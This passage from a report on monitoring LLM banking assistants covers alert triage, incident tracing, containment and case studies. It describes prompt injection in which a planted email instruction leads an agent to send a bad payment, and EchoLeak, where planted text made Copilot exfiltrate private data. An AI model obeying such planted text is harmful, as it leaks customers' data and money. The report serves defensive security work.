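compared with 4 seconds if it reviewed everything. (The average hides the fact that about 97 customers in 100 wait 5 milliseconds and three wait 4 seconds.) About 59% of the alerts are real. But the ten attacks that the filter missed never reach the LLM, so even a perfect reviewer could catch only 90.

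The 2% is optimistic, because the harmless requests that the filter flags are the ones that look most like attacks. If the LLM confirmed 20% of them, there would be about 600 false alerts, and only one alert in eight would be real.

The bank could look for attacks the filter missed by also sending a random 1% of unflagged requests to the LLM, but this would be slow. The roughly 97,000 unflagged requests include ten missed attacks, so if they were one day's traffic, the sample would contain a missed attack about once every ten days. The bank can measure the filter much faster by planting harmless test attacks of a known kind, though the result applies only to that kind of attack.

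The second tier can dismiss real attacks along with false alerts. In an experiment reported in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026), an LLM reviewed alerts that a detector had assembled from several events. For each alert, it received up to 25 events and details such as the person's role and usual working hours. It closed about 90% of the false alerts, reducing them from 33 a day to about 3, but it also closed 21 to 31 of the 59 alerts in which the events it received included part of an attack.

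The detector had caught 39 of 73 attacks. The review left 12 to 17 of those without an alert, so the share of attacks still visible to analysts fell from 53% to between 30% and 37%. The LLM's input contained evidence of the attack in those 59 cases, so more data alone would not have fixed the problem. Until an LLM reviewer does better on the bank's own cases, the bank should let it sort the queue but not close alerts about payments.

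### Triage

Triage means deciding which alerts to investigate first. A simple score is the probability that an alert is real multiplied by the harm if it is. An alert with a 5% chance of being a stolen payment of 12,000 euros has an expected loss of 600 euros. An alert that is 90% likely to be a runaway search costing 40 euros has an expected loss of 36 euros, so the payment alert comes first even though it is probably false.

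An alert's urgency also depends on how much time is left to act. If the payment leaves the bank in ten minutes, an analyst who gets to it after an hour can only try to recover the money. Alerts from exact checks should also reach responders quickly. If the client has served Anna's cache entry to Ben, the alert needs almost no interpretation, and every further minute may expose another customer.

One cause can produce many alerts. A tampered policy page might lead to 300 wrong answers in a morning, and analysts who open each alert separately will repeat the same work. Grouping alerts by document, tool, model version and account turns them into one incident. The bank should also track the share of alerts on which nobody makes a decision. A rise in this share shows that the team is receiving more alerts than it can handle, which the false alarm rate alone would not reveal.

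### Tracing an incident back to its cause

An analyst who has confirmed a bad payment works backwards through the log. The payment's account number came from a mailbox search, the search returned an email, and the email contained an instruction. Zhang and colleagues want software to report this order of events and the root cause automatically. The analyst then searches forwards from the email to find every conversation, memory note and cache entry it influenced. This requires each answer's record to list the documents and memory entries the model received.

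The order of events doesn't prove that the email caused the payment. The bank can test this by disconnecting the payment tool and replaying the session several times with the email and several times without it. If the wrong payment request appears in eight of ten replays with the email and in none of ten without it, the email is very likely the cause.

Closed models make this harder, especially for outside investigators. Zhang and colleagues argue that an outside team with access only to inputs and outputs can't reliably attribute an incident to leaked prompt text or to a hidden failure of alignment (the training meant to make a model behave as intended). They ask cloud providers for a standard interface that would give investigators the minimum they need without revealing how the model works.

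The lack of access is less serious for a bank than for an independent researcher, because the bank has its own documents, prompts and tool records. But replaying an incident is informative only if the replay uses the same model. If the provider has replaced the model since the incident, the bank may be unable to reproduce the failure. A contract can require the provider to report version changes and keep old versions available for investigations.

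### Containment and recovery

Blocking a payment stops one action, while containment stops the cause from doing further harm. Recovery then repairs what it has already damaged. Both depend on where the fault lies:

| Fault | Containment | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| A tampered page in the document index | Return to the last approved index | Restore recent legitimate updates and correct the answers based on the page |
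| A replaced model file | Return to a model with a trusted hash | Find out who could write to the model store, and repeat the tests |
| A tool with too many permissions | Disable the tool and its credentials | Issue new credentials with narrower permissions |
| A cache that mixes up customers | Switch off the cache | Correct the cache index and inform the affected customers |

Containment can disrupt legitimate use. If the bank disables the payment tool to stop an attacker, customers cannot use it either. Staff need to know in advance who may make that decision and which alerts justify it, because acting on a false alarm would cause an outage.

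Recovery takes longest when a false statement has spread. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, an agent summarizing a meeting mistakes a sarcastic comment for an agreement and saves the summary to a shared memory, where other agents use it as a fact. Correcting the summary doesn't change the work those agents have since done. Zhang and colleagues propose measuring the time between a correction and the removal of the outdated text from memory. The bank should apply the same measure to caches and to any document that an agent wrote in the meantime.

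They also list retraining, new instructions and stronger alignment as possible repairs. A bank that rents its model can change the instructions itself but usually has to ask the provider for retraining or stronger alignment. The bank can also add the incident to its own test set and replay it before switching the tool back on.

### EchoLeak

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant with access to a company's emails, documents and chats. Planted text could make Copilot send private data to an attacker without any action by the user. According to Willison (2025), researchers at Aim Labs reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. Information Security Buzz reports that Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May. Microsoft published an advisory in June that classified the flaw as critical, according to SecurityWeek's *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data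 via Microsoft 365 Copilot*.

Microsoft learned of the flaw from outside researchers, not from an alert about a live attack, and fixed it about four months later. Customers had nothing to install and no way to fix the flaw themselves.

Microsoft told Fortune (2025) that no customers had been affected. Checking a claim like that requires logs that cover the whole period the flaw existed, including the months before anyone knew what to search for. A log of file permissions would not have been enough, because Copilot was meant to reach only files its user could open, so each access might have looked legitimate. Willison points to the combination of private data, untrusted text and a way to send data out. A monitor that records all three under one request number might detect that combination.

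### The Binance theft

The theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in October 2026 involved much more than an LLM-enabled application. Binance (2026) lists "compromised internal AI tooling" among the attackers' methods, alongside fake job interviews, malicious downloads and access to engineers' computers. The company's account gives this timeline, in UTC for the night of the theft:

| Time | Event |
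|---|---|
| June | Security staff detect an anomaly after an engineer downloads tampered software, replace the computer and change the related credentials |
| September | Attackers contact another engineer and hold fake job interviews |
| 29 October, 20:05–20:09 | Five wallets send 233 million units of the currency XRP to the attackers |
| Later that evening | After transfers in two more currencies, an internal alert reports large movements; Binance investigates and suspends withdrawals |
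| 23:56 | The last unauthorized transfer becomes final |
| 30 October, 00:10 | Binance clears the attackers' standing permission over a wallet |

The monitoring worked in June, and staff responded to what they had found, but the attackers had already learned the roles of the engineer and of colleagues on the wallet team. In hindsight, the anomaly looks like an early step in a longer campaign. That would have been hard to recognize at the time, because Binance counted 57 suspected North Korean cases in 2026. Investigators can still keep closed incidents searchable, so that a later alert about the same team brings up the earlier one.

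The October alert reacted to the size of the transfers, so it came after money had left. Binance reports that the attackers used an internal signing service to start transactions outside the normal withdrawal process. A temporal rule could check for this before each signature:

□ ∀x (sign(x) → ◆ requested(x))

Every transaction the service signs must match an earlier withdrawal request. Enforcing this rule might have stopped the transfers at the start, provided the attackers could not also forge the requests or switch off the check.

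Containing the attack took about four hours from the first transfer. Suspending withdrawals wasn't enough, because the attackers had obtained a permission over one wallet that worked independently of Binance's withdrawal system. The staff had to develop a special procedure to revoke it. A bank's assistant can create similar permissions, such as a standing payment order or an access key, that remain valid after someone disables the assistant. The response plan therefore needs a list of every permission the assistant can create and a tested way to cancel each one.

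The explanation of the cause also changed. On 30 October, Binance's *Security Incident Update* suggested that an engineer's compromised laptop might have given the attacker access. Four days later, the company described a multi-stage campaign. By then it had closed the identified entry points and rebuilt or replaced the systems involved. *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* (Cabral, 2026) reports that the company also revoked the affected engineers' credentials.

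ABC News' *FBI blames North Korea for stolen billions from Binance in biggest hack* (2026) reports that the FBI attributed the theft to North Korea. By 3 November, Binance and its partners had frozen or intercepted some $2.85 billion of the about $6.34 billion stolen. SecurityWeek's *FBI Says US Seized $1.2 Billion Worth of Cryptocurrency Stolen From Binance* (2026) reports that the US seized more than $1.2 billion. The seized amount may overlap with the $2.85 billion, so adding the two could overstate the recovery.

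### Red teaming, guardrails and better-aligned models

A bank could reasonably ask whether the money for all this monitoring would be better spent on preventing attacks, for example through red teaming, in which people attack a system with permission to find its weaknesses. EchoLeak supports spending on prevention, since researchers found the flaw and, by Microsoft's account, no customer was harmed. Zhang and colleagues argue that red teaming happens at intervals and covers only the attacks testers think of, while attackers keep inventing new ones against the running system.

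Part of that reply also applies to monitoring, because somebody has to think of a threat before choosing a signal for it. But unlike a red team's report, a log lets the application's owner answer questions that nobody had thought of when it was written. Once researchers report a new flaw, the owner can search last year's records for signs that someone has already exploited it.

Guardrails filter inputs and outputs or block forbidden actions, so they can act before harm occurs. Zhang and colleagues object that guardrails check single inputs, outputs or sequences of actions without a view of the whole application. This objection is convincing in Ben's case, because he received Anna's overdraft limit in an answer that looked normal. It is less convincing as a general argument against guardrails, since an engineer can give a guardrail the cache owner's identity and let it block the answer. A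 program's effectiveness depends on which records it receives and whether it runs in time. A bank can use the same records for blocking and for later investigation.

The argument for better-aligned models is that they remove the problem at its source by ignoring planted instructions. Zhang and colleagues reply that no model can be perfect, which is true but doesn't show that monitoring is worthwhile. As with checks on answers, a larger share of alerts is false when fewer attacks succeed. If one run in 10,000 contained a successful attack, only about one in 4,200 alerts from the generic rules would be real.

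Better models weaken the case for keeping records much less, because training a model can't prevent a programmer from indexing a cache incorrectly or a thief from using an engineer's credentials. A bank with a limited budget should probably put prevention and complete logs first, then add alerts where a check is nearly exact, such as comparing file hashes or cache owners.
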